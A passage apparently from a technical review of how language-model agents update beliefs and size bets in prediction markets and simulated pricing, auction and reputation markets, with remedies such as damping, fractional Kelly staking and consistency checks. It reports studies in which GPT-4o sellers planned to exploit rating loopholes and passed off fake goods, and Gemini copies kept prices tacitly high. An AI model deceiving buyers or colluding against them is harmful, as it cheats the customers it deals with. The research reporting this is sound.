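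A losing record also doesn't show whether bad forecasts or bad bet sizes caused the losses. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.95 to events that happen 70% of the time, much as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Nel's test, and buys contracts on them at the correct price of 0.70. If it buys one contract each time, it breaks even on average. If it instead sizes its bets by the Kelly rule, as the hydrologist's system does, it stakes 83% of its money each time. After seven wins and three losses, the expected result of ten bets, it has 4% of its starting money left.

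Researchers can separate the two causes by recalculating the record with the same forecasts and equal stakes. Here the loss would disappear, which shows that the forecasts caused it through the size of the bets. Researchers can also reduce the effect of luck by running two versions of an agent, identical except for how they update, on the same contracts at the same prices. Luck then affects both versions equally whenever they make the same bet, so any difference in profit comes only from the bets on which they disagree.

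## Simulated selling: prices, auctions and reputations

Traders can check their estimate of a contract's value against its market price, but sellers have to set prices themselves. They must work out what customers will pay and what competitors will charge, often knowing only which sales they made and which they lost. Three simulations from 2026 put language models in this position. They record who made the money, but none changes the loser's updating rule while keeping everything else the same, so none meets the standard of proof for exploitation.

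### Undercutting slow learners

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated two firms that sell identical goods. Each unit costs 0.10 to make, and customers buy 1,000 units per period from whichever firm is cheaper, or half from each if the prices are equal. No customer pays more than 0.36. The firms choose from 21 prices, from 0.10 to 0.36 in steps of 0.013. A monopolist would charge 0.36 and earn 260 per period. Two competing firms have a reason to undercut each other until the price falls to 0.126 or less, where each earns at most 13.

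Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, ran one firm. Every 25 periods, it received a summary of its own sales and profits at each price, but not its rival's prices. It wrote notes for later use and gave each of the 21 prices a probability, and a program used those probabilities to draw its prices for the next 25 periods. The other firm used one of four standard learning algorithms. Against each, the language model earned an average of 71% to 72% of the firms' combined profit over 2,000 periods and ten runs, or roughly 46 per period compared with 18 for its rival.

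The language model won by charging less. In the last 200 periods, it had the lower price 57% to 60% of the time and the higher price 28% to 38% of the time. Its rivals were still experimenting with high prices. Exp3 picked a price at random 30% of the time throughout the contest, and BM-RM did so half the time. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, versions of such algorithms that experiment less over time typically needed about 640,000 periods of competing with one another to settle at competitive prices.

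BM-RM did no better than the others, because its guarantee of low swap regret applies only in the long run.

To test their explanation, Bichler and colleagues wrote a simple rule that imitates the language model. The rule scores each price by its recent profits and subtracts a penalty for every step above the price it has recently used most. It then mixes the result with its recent choices, so it changes course slowly. When this rule replaced the language model in the same contests, its final prices differed from the model's by 0.020 on average, a closer match than any alternative they tried. The rule has no model of the rival, so the language model may not have needed one either. The rule can also be beaten, because some sequences of rival prices make its regret grow in proportion to time.

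### Slow learning or wrong beliefs

Exp3 holds no belief about its rival. It keeps a weight for each price and raises the weight when that price earns a profit. If it charges 0.20 and sells nothing, it learns only about 0.20, although every higher price would also have failed in that period. If it makes a sale at 0.20, it doesn't infer that lower prices would also have sold. Its main flaw is that it learns slowly because it draws too little from each result. It also loses money by experimenting, but that loss is the cost of gathering information rather than the result of a mistaken belief.

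An algorithm that receives the rival's price can calculate what each of the 21 prices would have earned, so it learns much faster. Bichler and colleagues tested three such algorithms against a language model. The language model had a different set-up, in which it received both firms' past prices and chose one price each period. The table also includes two slower-learning algorithms and a fixed rule for comparison. Each row is a single run.

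| Rival | What the rival uses | Periods | Language model's share of profit | Combined profit, as share of monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | Its own profits | 300 | 63% | 32% |
| PPO | Its own profits | 230 | 66% | 38% |
| Coin betting | What every price would have earned | 300 | 29% | 54% |
| Weighted fictitious play | What every price would have earned | 100 | 46% | 21% |
| Full-information regret matching | What every price would have earned | 300 | 75% | 16% |
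| Undercut-last | The language model's last price | 86 | 84% | 69% |

Weighted fictitious play is the only algorithm here with an explicit belief about its rival. It predicts that the next price will resemble recent ones, giving each period 10% less weight than the one after it, and picks the best reply to that prediction. This belief is crude because it does not account for how the language model will react, but the algorithm still finished ahead. The language model's 75% share against regret matching is less impressive than it looks because the firms earned most of their profit at prices close to cost.

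Against the coin-betting algorithm, the language model itself seems to have held the wrong belief. It repeatedly set high prices, and the algorithm stayed one or two steps below them and took the sales. The language model stopped doing this only after about 200 periods. In its notes throughout these experiments, it often wrote about leading prices upward and avoiding price wars, although the reasons a model writes down may not be the real reasons for its actions.

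These results suggest that speed mattered more than accurate beliefs about the rival, but they don't settle the question, because the language model that beat slow learners over ten runs never faced the fast ones.

The undercut-last rule is a more direct example of a wrong expectation losing money. It always charges one step less than the language model's previous price, which works only if the model doesn't change its price. After the model charges 0.36, the rule will charge 0.347, so the model can charge 0.334 and take every sale. The rule will then charge 0.321, and the model can charge 0.308. In the experiment, the language model returned to 0.36 every five periods and then undercut the rule in this way. A rival needs only to know the rule, which it can learn by watching a few prices.

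### A belief about each customer

Real customers want different things, and a seller who learns what each one wants can offer a better product as well as a better price. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an auction market where a language model competes for 24 customers over about 79 rounds. For each customer, the model sets a price and chooses a level from 0 to 4 for each of the product's three features, A, B and C. The customer picks the offer whose value to them exceeds its price by the most. The model's three rivals are simple programs, each able to supply one feature cheaply. Each one always offers the same product, and it raises its price to a customer after winning and lowers it after losing.

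The model is told its own costs but not the customers' values or its rivals' costs. After each auction, it sees the winning product and price, and rewrites a note about what that customer seems to want. A single result gives it little information. Suppose the model offers level 3 of both A and B for $82 and loses to a rival offering level 4 of A alone for $76. The loss shows that level 3 of B is worth at most $6 more to the customer than the step from level 3 to level 4 of A. A win shows that the model's offer was the best, but not how much more it could have charged.

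The researchers know the customers' true values, so they can calculate what a seller with full knowledge would have earned in each auction. The table divides the model's shortfall into profit missed on lost sales and profit missed by charging too little on sales it won.

| Model | Auctions won | Profit per win | Total profit | Missed on lost sales | Missed by charging too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
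| Claude Opus 4.6, highest reasoning setting | 67.8% | $2.39 | $2,976 | $2,678 | $3,628 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.9% | $1.83 | $2,614 | $1,565 | $4,264 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 76.0% | $1.38 | $1,936 | $1,570 | $5,058 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 36.2% | $0.40 | $266 | $7,703 | $3,054 |

Better knowledge of customers probably raised profits. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost about a fifth as much profit to missed sales as it did without reasoning, and earned seven times as much overall. But reasoning may also have improved its arithmetic and pricing, and Ahmed and colleagues didn't score the model's notes against the customers' true values, so the evidence linking beliefs to profit is indirect.

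When a model offered the wrong product, a rival made the sale, and when it charged too little, the customer kept the difference. Some of this undercharging may have been sensible caution, since a seller can only find the most a customer will pay by raising the price until it loses a sale.

Even the best model earned less than a third of what it could have earned with full knowledge. As a baseline, the researchers ran Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that tries each option in proportion to the estimated probability that it is best. It earned $1,426, which beat about half the models at their default settings. The baseline was weak because it counted a win with a $1 margin the same as one with a $12 margin, so it learned to win auctions rather than to make money.

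### When customers change their minds

Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers swapped their preferences for two of the features, without any announcement. By the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro was winning these customers slightly more often than at its best before the change. Claude Opus 4.6's win rate with them was about 12 percentage points below its earlier best, and GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about 19 points below theirs. GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 had improved the fastest in the first 30 rounds.

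A model can notice its losses but still fail to revise its belief properly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had won one customer in 30 of 34 rounds by offering level 4 of A and level 3 of C for $85. Then the customer's preferences for A and B switched. The model called its first loss an anomaly and cut the price by $1. After five losses, it decided that its rivals must have lower costs. It went back to its old product at the lowest price it could afford and lost all 35 remaining rounds. Offering level 4 of B instead of A would have cost it the same and given the customer as much value as before.

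Treating the first loss as an anomaly was reasonable. Suppose a customer has a 2% chance of changing preferences in any round, and a previously successful offer loses 5% of the time if preferences haven't changed and 95% of the time if they have. By Bayes' rule, one loss raises the probability of a change to about 28%, and a second raises it to about 88%. By the fifth loss, a change is almost certain. Sonnet underreacted to the later losses and then settled on the wrong explanation.

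GPT-5.3 failed differently with another customer. After the change, it tried many products, but each had only one feature. The best product combined all three features, and GPT-5.3 never tried it in any of the five runs the researchers examined. Its mistake resembles that of an agent with a misspecified prior.

Revising beliefs quickly didn't guarantee the highest profit. Opus 4.6 earned about as much as Gemini, despite recovering less well, because it charged more per sale. Half the customers never changed their preferences, and none did in the first 30 rounds. Slow revision would presumably reduce profit more in a market where preferences changed more often.

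### Sellers who know more than buyers

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market where sellers can lie about their products, which they couldn't do in the auctions above. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality product costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. A seller who passes off a low-quality product as a high-quality one makes $6 instead of $4, and the buyer loses $4. Buyers learn the quality only after paying, and then rate the seller.

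The researchers questioned the sellers before they acted, to see whether they intended to exploit five known weaknesses of rating systems.

| Weakness | How a seller can use it | Rate of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Cheat near the end, when future ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Re-entry | Escape a bad record by returning under a new identity | 63% |
| Initial window | Cheat before buyers have any ratings to go on | 43% |
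| Value imbalance | Earn good ratings on cheap goods, then cheat on expensive ones | 23% |
| Reputation lag | Cheat while recent bad ratings are still hidden | 16% |

Nobody told the sellers to exploit these weaknesses, but their instructions were to maximise profit and allowed them to advertise any quality, regardless of what they made. Asking a model about a loophole may also suggest it. The sellers cheated much less than their answers implied. In markets with ratings alone, an average of 46 of the 357 products sold were fakes, or about 13%.

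Ratings could do little to restrain these sellers, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did so, even from badly rated sellers. GPT-4o was far more honest than its instructions required. A seller interested only in profit could have spent its whole $18 budget each round on making nine fakes and earned $54, compared with $16 from four genuine high-quality products.

The buyers also may not have held mistaken beliefs. A buyer gains $4 from a genuine high-quality product and loses $4 on a fake, so buying is worthwhile on average if fewer than half are fakes. Roughly a fifth of the products advertised as high quality were fakes, so buyers who knew this would still have gained on average by buying. They could have done better by avoiding the worst sellers, but Lei and colleagues don't report what buyers believed about each one. The experiment shows sellers taking advantage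 of information that buyers lacked, which they could also do to buyers who updated their beliefs perfectly.

The researchers then let sellers back their claims with a deposit, which they call a warrant. A seller puts up $8 behind a claim of high quality. A buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim and receives the deposit if it is false. The seller loses $2 on a challenged fake, and cheating is less profitable than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of fakes. A buyer should challenge if the chance of a fake is above one in eight, so the rule works even if buyers have only a rough idea of whom to trust.

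With warrants available, fakes fell to 14 of 462 sales, or about 3%. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485. Both sides gained because sellers made more high-quality products, each of which creates $8 of value to share, compared with $2 for a low-quality one.

But deposits were optional, and a fake sold without one still earned $6. Since buyers bought everything, a seller intent on profit would have sold its fakes without deposits. The improvement therefore depended partly on GPT-4o's behavior, and a newer model might behave differently. The results come from five runs for each set of rules.

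Warrants also did less to stop cheating when the researchers sent sellers messages about a price war. Sellers then sold about eight fakes per run with warrants and ten without. When the messages were about higher fees or debts, sellers sold at most one fake with warrants and seven to nine without.

Warrants work only if buyers can recognise a fake once they have it. In markets for expert services, such as car repairs, a customer may never learn whether the work was necessary. A rating or a challenge then depends on the same poor information that let the expert overcharge.

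### Why collusion is a different matter

Language-model sellers can also profit together at buyers' expense. Bichler and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 3 Flash compete, with each seeing the other's past prices and setting a new price every period. Prices stayed high, and buyers kept only 15% of the value that trade created. When two copies used the set-up that had undercut the slow learners, they competed prices down and buyers kept 95%.

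Economists call this behaviour tacit collusion if sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement, although Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its legal meaning. It doesn't require anyone to hold mistaken beliefs. If both firms charge 0.36, each earns 130 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 0.347 earns 247 for one period, a gain of 117. If its rival responds by cutting prices to the competitive level, the firm then earns at most 13 per period, at least 117 less than if both had kept their prices at 0.36. A seller that expects this response and leaves its price alone may be judging its rival correctly. Buyers also know what they are paying, and they pay it because no seller offers a lower price.

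Better updating therefore wouldn't protect the buyers, and might help sellers learn that undercutting is unprofitable. The information available to sellers mattered more. In a related market with two slightly different products, hiding the rival's price roughly halved the rise above competitive prices, as did replacing the full price history with a summary. Sellers can also keep prices high without reasoning about each other. Two copies of the UCB algorithm, which tracks only its own profits, were still charging close to the maximum after ten million periods.

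A seller that is repeatedly undercut isn't necessarily being exploited by its rival, because it may still earn far more than it would under competitive pricing. In one run, a language model held its price at 0.36 for the last 100 periods, while a second model matched that price two thirds of the time and charged one step less in the rest. The second took 66% of the profit. The first lost sales to it but still earned about 87 per period, compared with at most 13 if both had charged competitive prices. The extra profit of both sellers came from buyers, who paid higher prices.

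## Limiting how far beliefs and bets can move

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 35 auctions in a row because it held on to an outdated belief about a customer, while Llama-3.1-70B changed its beliefs about poker hands three to six times too much. A designer who can't correct errors like these can still reduce the damage by controlling how far the agent's beliefs move or how much money it stakes on them.

### Moving part of the way

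A damped agent calculates a posterior as usual, then moves only a fixed fraction of the way from its prior to that posterior. Suppose an agent counts the adviser's report twice, so a prediction of approval moves it from 0.50 to 0.94 when the correct posterior is 0.80. If it moves only halfway, it stops at 0.72. It then underreacts, so von Beringe and Whitmeyer's theorem implies that a rival who can't see the news can't exploit it.

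The designer needs to know roughly how much the agent overreacts. Starting from even odds, an agent that counts every report twice is safe if it moves only halfway toward the belief it calculates, however accurate the adviser is. An agent that counts every report six times may have to limit itself to a sixth of the way. Damping doesn't help an agent that moves in the wrong direction, and Llama's poker updates were almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

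Damping reduces the losses of an agent that overreacts to evidence, but it costs money when the agent already updates correctly. In the market of Easley and colleagues, where agents divide their wealth according to their beliefs, an agent that moves to 0.94 when the correct belief is 0.80 loses about 0.115 in log wealth per round to a rival who updates correctly. Moving only halfway, to 0.72, cuts the loss to 0.017. An agent that calculates the correct 0.80 would lose nothing by moving all the way, but if it moves only halfway, it ends at 0.65 and loses 0.054 per round.

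Damping doesn't stop a rival from exploiting the agent if he knows the news, or if he uses Lewis's bets to trade both before and after it. Lewis's bets require the rival to know in advance how the agent will err, which he can predict from a fixed damping rule.

### Keeping every hypothesis alive

An ordinary Bayesian can become so sure of one hypothesis that it takes a very long time to notice a change. Easley and colleagues propose what they call a robust Bayesian update. After each round t, the agent applies Bayes' rule, adds 1/t² to the weight of every hypothesis, and divides by the new total so that the weights again add up to 1. With K hypotheses, and w the weight that Bayes' rule gives, the new weight is

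(w + 1/t²) / (1 + K/t²).

Suppose regulators approve 70% of drugs for 100 rounds and 30% after that, and the agent's two hypotheses are these rates. Each approval multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each refusal divides them by 7/3. After 70 approvals and 30 refusals, the ordinary Bayesian's odds are (7/3)^40, or about 520 trillion to 1. Once the approval rate falls, every ten rounds bring about four more refusals than approvals, so the odds take roughly another 100 rounds to return to even.

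The robust agent has just added 1/10,000 to each weight, so its odds can't be much above 10,000 to 1. It needs only about 11 more refusals than approvals to return to even odds, which takes at most about 27 rounds.

While an agent believes 0.7 and the truth is 0.3, it loses about 0.34 in log wealth per round. The ordinary Bayesian therefore loses about 34 after the shift, and the robust agent loses at most about 9. If they had equal wealth when the rate changed, the robust agent ends up roughly 50 billion times as rich. But even the robust agent may keep only a ten-thousandth of its wealth relative to a rival who knew about the shift when it happened.

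Easley and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robust agent's regret grows at most in proportion to n × ln(T), where n is the number of periods with different rates. The benchmark uses advance knowledge of every shift. If the rate never changes, the regret stays below a constant. An ordinary Bayesian's regret can grow in proportion to T after a single shift.

Each addition takes weight away from the true hypothesis, so its size matters. The additions of 1/t² shrink fast enough that the total loss they cause stays finite. A constant addition would let the agent adapt faster, but it would also keep some weight on false hypotheses forever, so losses would grow in proportion to time.

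With two hypotheses and no shift, the earlier comparison with a fund shows that the robust agent loses at most about 3.0 in log wealth to someone who knew the truth from the start, compared with about 0.7 for the ordinary Bayesian. Most of the difference comes from the first few rounds, when 1/t² is large enough to wipe out much of what the agent has learned. Starting the count at t = 10 would reduce the difference to about 0.2.

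The minimum weight would also have prevented Gemini 2.5 Pro from wrongly ruling out two protein classes. But the rule can't add a hypothesis that the agent never listed, so an agent with a misspecified prior can still lose money at a steady rate.

An agent that changes its mind faster is also easier to mislead. After 100 rounds, a rival who can plant false evidence needs about 40 false refusals to bring the ordinary Bayesian back to even odds, but only about 11 to do the same to the robust one.

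### Switching to a second learner

Easley and colleagues propose a fallback for agents with misspecified priors. The agent bets as a Bayesian while calculating how a no-regret learner would have done on the same outcomes. If its Bayesian bets fall too far behind the learner's, it switches permanently to the learner's bets, which already take the earlier outcomes into account.

The agent tracks D, the logarithm of how many times richer the learner's bets would have made it. It switches at the first round t in which D reaches

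L × √(2t × ln(π²t² / (6δλ))).

L is the most D can change in one round, and it depends on the smallest share of wealth the agent may put on any outcome. λ is the smallest starting weight of any hypothesis, and δ is the chance of a false switch that the designer will accept. For a market that lasts T rounds, Easley and colleagues set δ to 1/T.

To see why false switches are rare, suppose the true hypothesis is drawn at random according to the Bayesian's starting weights. The Bayesian's bet is then the best available in every round, so the learner can't expect to gain on it. D can rise only by chance, and a standard inequality for sums of bounded steps shows that the chance that D is above the threshold in round t is at most 6δλ / (π²t²). These bounds add up to δλ over all rounds. Each hypothesis had at least a λ chance of being drawn, so the chance of a false switch is at most δ whichever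 hypothesis is true.

If the truth is on the Bayesian's list, the agent's expected regret therefore stays below a constant. If it isn't, the regret exceeds the learner's by at most the threshold plus L, which grows slightly faster than √T. The regret per round still shrinks to zero.

Requiring an agent to put a minimum share on each outcome is weak protection when wealth compounds. In a simulation by Easley and colleagues, a Bayesian agent with three hypotheses settles on a probability of 0.8 when the truth is 0.7. If the market lasts a million rounds and the agent must put at least 10% on each outcome, it doesn't switch until about round 560,000. By then, it would have been richer by a factor with more than 6,800 digits if it had made the learner's bets.

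A much lower threshold would work. Nobody without foreknowledge has more than a 1% chance of ever becoming 100 times richer than an agent that starts with the same wealth and bets the true probabilities. A Bayesian that began with a third of its weight on the truth always has at least a third of that agent's wealth. So if it switched once the learner was 300 times richer, it would have at most a 1% chance of switching wrongly. In the example, it would switch after a few hundred rounds, but by then it would have lost nearly everything relative to the learner.

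The agent could avoid most of this loss by giving half its money to each strategy at the start and never moving any between them. It would always have at least half of what the better strategy alone would have earned. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that this kind of guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent has chosen. But if the Bayesian strategy was right all along, the agent may end up with half the wealth it could have had.

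### Staking less

The Kelly rule also gives the fraction of its wealth an agent should spend on a single event contract. If the price is m and the agent believes the probability is p, with p above m, the fraction is (p − m) / (1 − m). This maximises the growth of wealth if p is correct, but if p is too high, the agent bets too much.

Suppose the price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.55 and the agent believes it is 0.75. The agent is right that the contract is underpriced, and every unit it stakes earns 0.10 on average. But under the Kelly rule it stakes half its wealth, so a win multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. Its log wealth therefore falls by about 0.089 per round on average, since 0.55 × ln(1.5) + 0.45 × ln(0.5) ≈ −0.089.

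The table shows what happens if the agent stakes only part of the Kelly amount. The last column gives its money after 55 wins and 45 losses, starting from 1,000.

| Share of the Kelly stake | Fraction of wealth staked | Change in log wealth per round | Money after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | −0.089 | 0.14 |
| Half | 25% | −0.007 | 510 |
| A quarter | 12.5% | +0.005 | 1,600 |
| A tenth | 5% | +0.004 | 1,460 |

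An agent that knew the true probability would stake 10%, so the quarter stake is close to ideal here. But if the agent's belief of 0.75 had been correct, the quarter stake would have produced only about 42% of the full stake's growth, and the half stake about 73%.

The loss at the full stake follows from a formula in Grady, Parker and colleagues' *KellyBench* (2026). A full Kelly bettor's growth rate equals the relative entropy of the price minus that of the bettor's belief, both measured against the true probability. The price is wrong by 0.05, which gives 0.005, and the belief is wrong by 0.20, which gives 0.094, so the growth rate is about −0.089. A full Kelly bettor therefore makes money in the long run only if its probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's.

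Staking less damps the agent's bets towards the market price instead of its prior. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction c of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount on a belief of c × p + (1 − c) × m, where p is the agent's belief and m is the market price. With c at a quarter, the agent in the example bets as if it believed 0.5625. They also give a way to choose c. If the agent's belief rests on 10 observations and it thinks the market's rests on another 30, c should be 10 / (10 + 30), or a quarter.

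*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives a similar rule from the reliability of a trader's estimates. If the trader's real advantage has variance s² across bets, and the errors in estimating it have variance τ², the trader should stake s² / (s² + τ²) of the Kelly amount. When the two variances are equal, the trader should stake half the Kelly amount, and staking the full amount produces no growth. A trader who has already shrunk the estimates to allow for error should stake the full Kelly amount, because reducing the stake as well would correct for the same error twice.

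A trader who doesn't know how reliable its estimates are can use its results to learn what fraction of the full Kelly bet to make. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest starting with equal trust in one's own belief and the market price, then shifting trust towards whichever has predicted better. The agent can do this by setting half its money aside and betting the other half by the full Kelly rule. It can't lose more than half its starting wealth, and it keeps at least half of what full Kelly betting would have earned. The agent that believes 0.75 would typically still have about 500 of its 1,000 after 100 rounds.

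If everyone stakes less, though, prices may settle more slowly. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 agents with fixed beliefs betting on an event with a probability of 0.5. When all of them made full Kelly bets, the price followed the event's observed frequency very closely. When they staked a fifth as much, the price kept swinging with recent results, as if each round counted about 4% less than the one after it.

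### Declining to trade

An agent can also hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of such ranges in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. The bottom of the range is the highest price at which the agent will buy, and the top is the lowest price at which it will sell. At any price in between, it doesn't trade.

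If the range is 0.45 to 0.65 and the true probability is 0.55, the agent won't accept any contract that loses it money on average. But a rival who has heard news that lowers the probability to 0.20 can still sell to the agent at 0.44. The range protects the agent only if it includes the probability given the rival's information.

Ranges can also rule out Dutch books without correcting the beliefs behind them. The agent that gives approval 0.60 and refusal 0.50 has an arbitrage profit of 0.05. If it lowers both buying prices by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, it pays exactly 1 for the pair. The same adjustment works for any set of events, because the arbitrage profit is the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. An agent that buys that far below its stated probabilities and sells that far above them can't suffer a guaranteed loss on any set of bets placed together. In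 Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return test, GPT-OSS-120B would on average have needed a gap of about 0.4 cents between its buying and selling prices on a $1 contract, and Mistral Small 3.2 about 40 cents.

A wider range protects an agent from more losses but also makes it miss more profitable bets. Suppose the agent that believes 0.75 knows its estimates can be off by 0.25 and so uses a range of 0.50 to 1. It won't buy at 0.50, so it avoids the ruinous full Kelly bet but also misses the small gain from the quarter stake. With a range from 0 to 1, it would never lose money because it would never trade.

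### Tests on language-model agents

Few experiments on language-model agents have varied only these limits, and the ones that come closest don't include a rival who tries to exploit the agent. Easley and colleagues propose two rules, but their simulations don't test either.

The most direct test of bet limits is in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025). Six models each started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so every bet lost 10% on average. When each bet had to be $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of its games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

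Capping the bet didn't remove this gap. The researchers tested three of the models with the same maximum in both versions, requiring them to bet the maximum every time in one and letting them choose any amount up to it in the other. When the models could choose, they kept playing and made many moderate bets, and they went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the cap.

A further test on LLaMA-3.1-8B suggests that the main danger was the freedom to change the stake after a loss. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the researchers set a $70 stake, in 5% when it chose one stake at the start and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round under the same $70 cap. Part of this difference may come from the rules, since a player who loses $70 out of $100 can't afford the same bet again. Many of the fixed-stake games also ended before the model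 placed a bet. The models were fairly small and old, and the best decision was always not to play, so the results may not apply to an agent with a real advantage.

Limits can also reduce profits. In a synthetic trading benchmark, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that an agent with positions capped at 20% had an average return of 0.243, compared with 0.459 under a looser policy with a 50% cap. The stricter policy also produced the smallest swings and the smallest fall from a peak. The policies also differed in how much the agent could trade, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the position cap.

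A researcher can measure the effect of bet size alone by running the same forecasts through different betting rules. Gu and colleagues did this for prediction markets and found that full Kelly betting reduced the compounded return to −100% for many models, because one large loss could wipe out almost all the money. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also replays stored forecasts through its trading program, which stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount because the probabilities are only estimates.

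Grady and colleagues let five models choose their own stakes over the 2023–24 English Premier League season, in five runs each. All five lost money on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which consistently staked a fraction of the Kelly amount, lost 11% and never went bankrupt. GPT-5.4 used a simpler staking schedule, lost 8% and also avoided bankruptcy. Each of the other three models lost everything in at least one run. Because the models chose their own staking rules, the two that avoided bankruptcy may have done better for other reasons, such as their forecasts, which were closer to the market's.

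Smaller stakes couldn't have made these models profitable, because their forecasts were worse than the bookmakers' and the odds included a margin of about 5%. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage and reduced its bets to pennies for the rest of the season. In another, Opus cut the fraction of the Kelly stake it bet from 0.25 to 0.15 after a series of losses.

Models that choose their own bet sizes may also bet more when they are less confident. In the World Cup test by Ding and colleagues, Claude tended to do this because it put large stakes on unlikely results that it thought the market had underpriced. Gemini staked an average of $84 out of a $100 budget, and its balance swung more than any other model's.

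A limit works only if something enforces it. In seven of Grady and colleagues' 25 runs, the model wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it to place bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) reports three runs in which models exceeded their betting budget by about 0.2% because they added up their stakes wrongly. A program that checks each order can catch both kinds of mistake, as long as the model can't switch it off.

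The limit also has to account for changes in risk. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows two groups of live trading agents over six months. A user setting fixed how much the agents borrowed to increase their positions, even as market volatility varied by a factor of 5.7, so the same position was far riskier at some times than at others. The paper recommends that the trading tool automatically reduce borrowing when volatility rises.

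An advertised limit may have no effect. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), an audit of options-trading agents, describes a system whose code contains limits on order size, but neither of the functions that check option orders applies them. Option orders therefore have no size cap, and the agent's possible loss is unlimited.

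## Consistency checks and training against a bettor

An agent can avoid a guaranteed loss by keeping a gap between its buying and selling prices, but it then misses some profitable trades, and its beliefs still contradict each other. A designer can instead look for the contradictions and correct them before a rival finds them. This requires knowing how the events are logically related, but not how they will turn out.

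### Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to a drug's approval and 0.6 to its refusal. If the regulator approves the drug, the squared errors are 0.16 for approval and 0.36 for refusal, a total of 0.52. Moving both probabilities to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.50. The totals are the same if the regulator refuses, so the move reduces the total error whatever the regulator decides.

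Replacing a set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set is called projection. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues to show that projection always lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved. Here each probability moves by 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the error falls by exactly that amount.

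The guarantee covers only the combined accuracy of the two forecasts. If the regulator approves the drug, lowering the forecast of approval from 0.6 to 0.5 makes that forecast worse, and all of the improvement comes from the forecast of refusal.

Projection doesn't recover the true probabilities either. Suppose approval has a true probability of 0.9, and the agent gives 0.9 to approval and 0.4 to refusal. Anyone can sell it both contracts for 1.30 and make a guaranteed profit of 0.30. Projection changes the agent's probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which removes that guarantee. But a rival who knows the true probability can now buy approval at 0.75 and sell refusal at 0.25, gaining an average of 0.15 on each. The rival's expected profit is still 0.30, but the rival now needs to know more than the agent and takes on risk.

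Dragonevskiy tested projection on a small language model's answers to 206 pairs of factual questions. For pairs made up of a claim and its negation, projection raised the share of answers on the correct side of 0.5 from 52.7% to 61.2%. For pairs made up of two phrasings of one claim, the share fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. This drop is consistent with the guarantee, because projection can reduce the total squared error while moving a correct answer to the wrong side of 0.5. If the phrasings of a true claim get 0.55 and 0.35, for example, projection moves both to 0.45. The total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605, but neither answer is now correct.

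### Ten checks on a forecaster

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that finds such contradictions automatically. GPT-4o takes existing forecasting questions and writes related ones, such as a question's negation or a combination of two questions. A forecaster answers each question separately, and the system measures how far the answers violate one of ten consistency rules.

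The researchers score a contradiction by treating the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of Hanson's automated market maker, with its constant set to 1. A trader who moves a contract's price from a to p earns ln(p/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't. The score is the largest total profit a trader can guarantee by moving the prices.

For an event and its negation, suppose the forecaster gives approval a and refusal r. The trader moves them to p and 1 − p. Its profit is 2 × ln(p) − ln(a(1 − r)) if the regulator approves the drug, and 2 × ln(1 − p) − ln((1 − a)r) if it refuses. The trader guarantees the most by choosing the p that makes these equal, and earns

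−2 × ln(√(a(1 − r)) + √((1 − a)r)).

Under the market-maker score, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing any of the checks. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.057, nearly six times as much, because errors near 0 and 1 can lead to very large losses. The arbitrage profit defined earlier is 0.05 for both pairs, since each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1.

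The table shows the ten rules for events P, Q and R. The last two columns give the correlation between a forecaster's score on each check and its Brier score. A positive figure means that forecasters with larger contradictions were less accurate.

| Check | Rule for coherent forecasts | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
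| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
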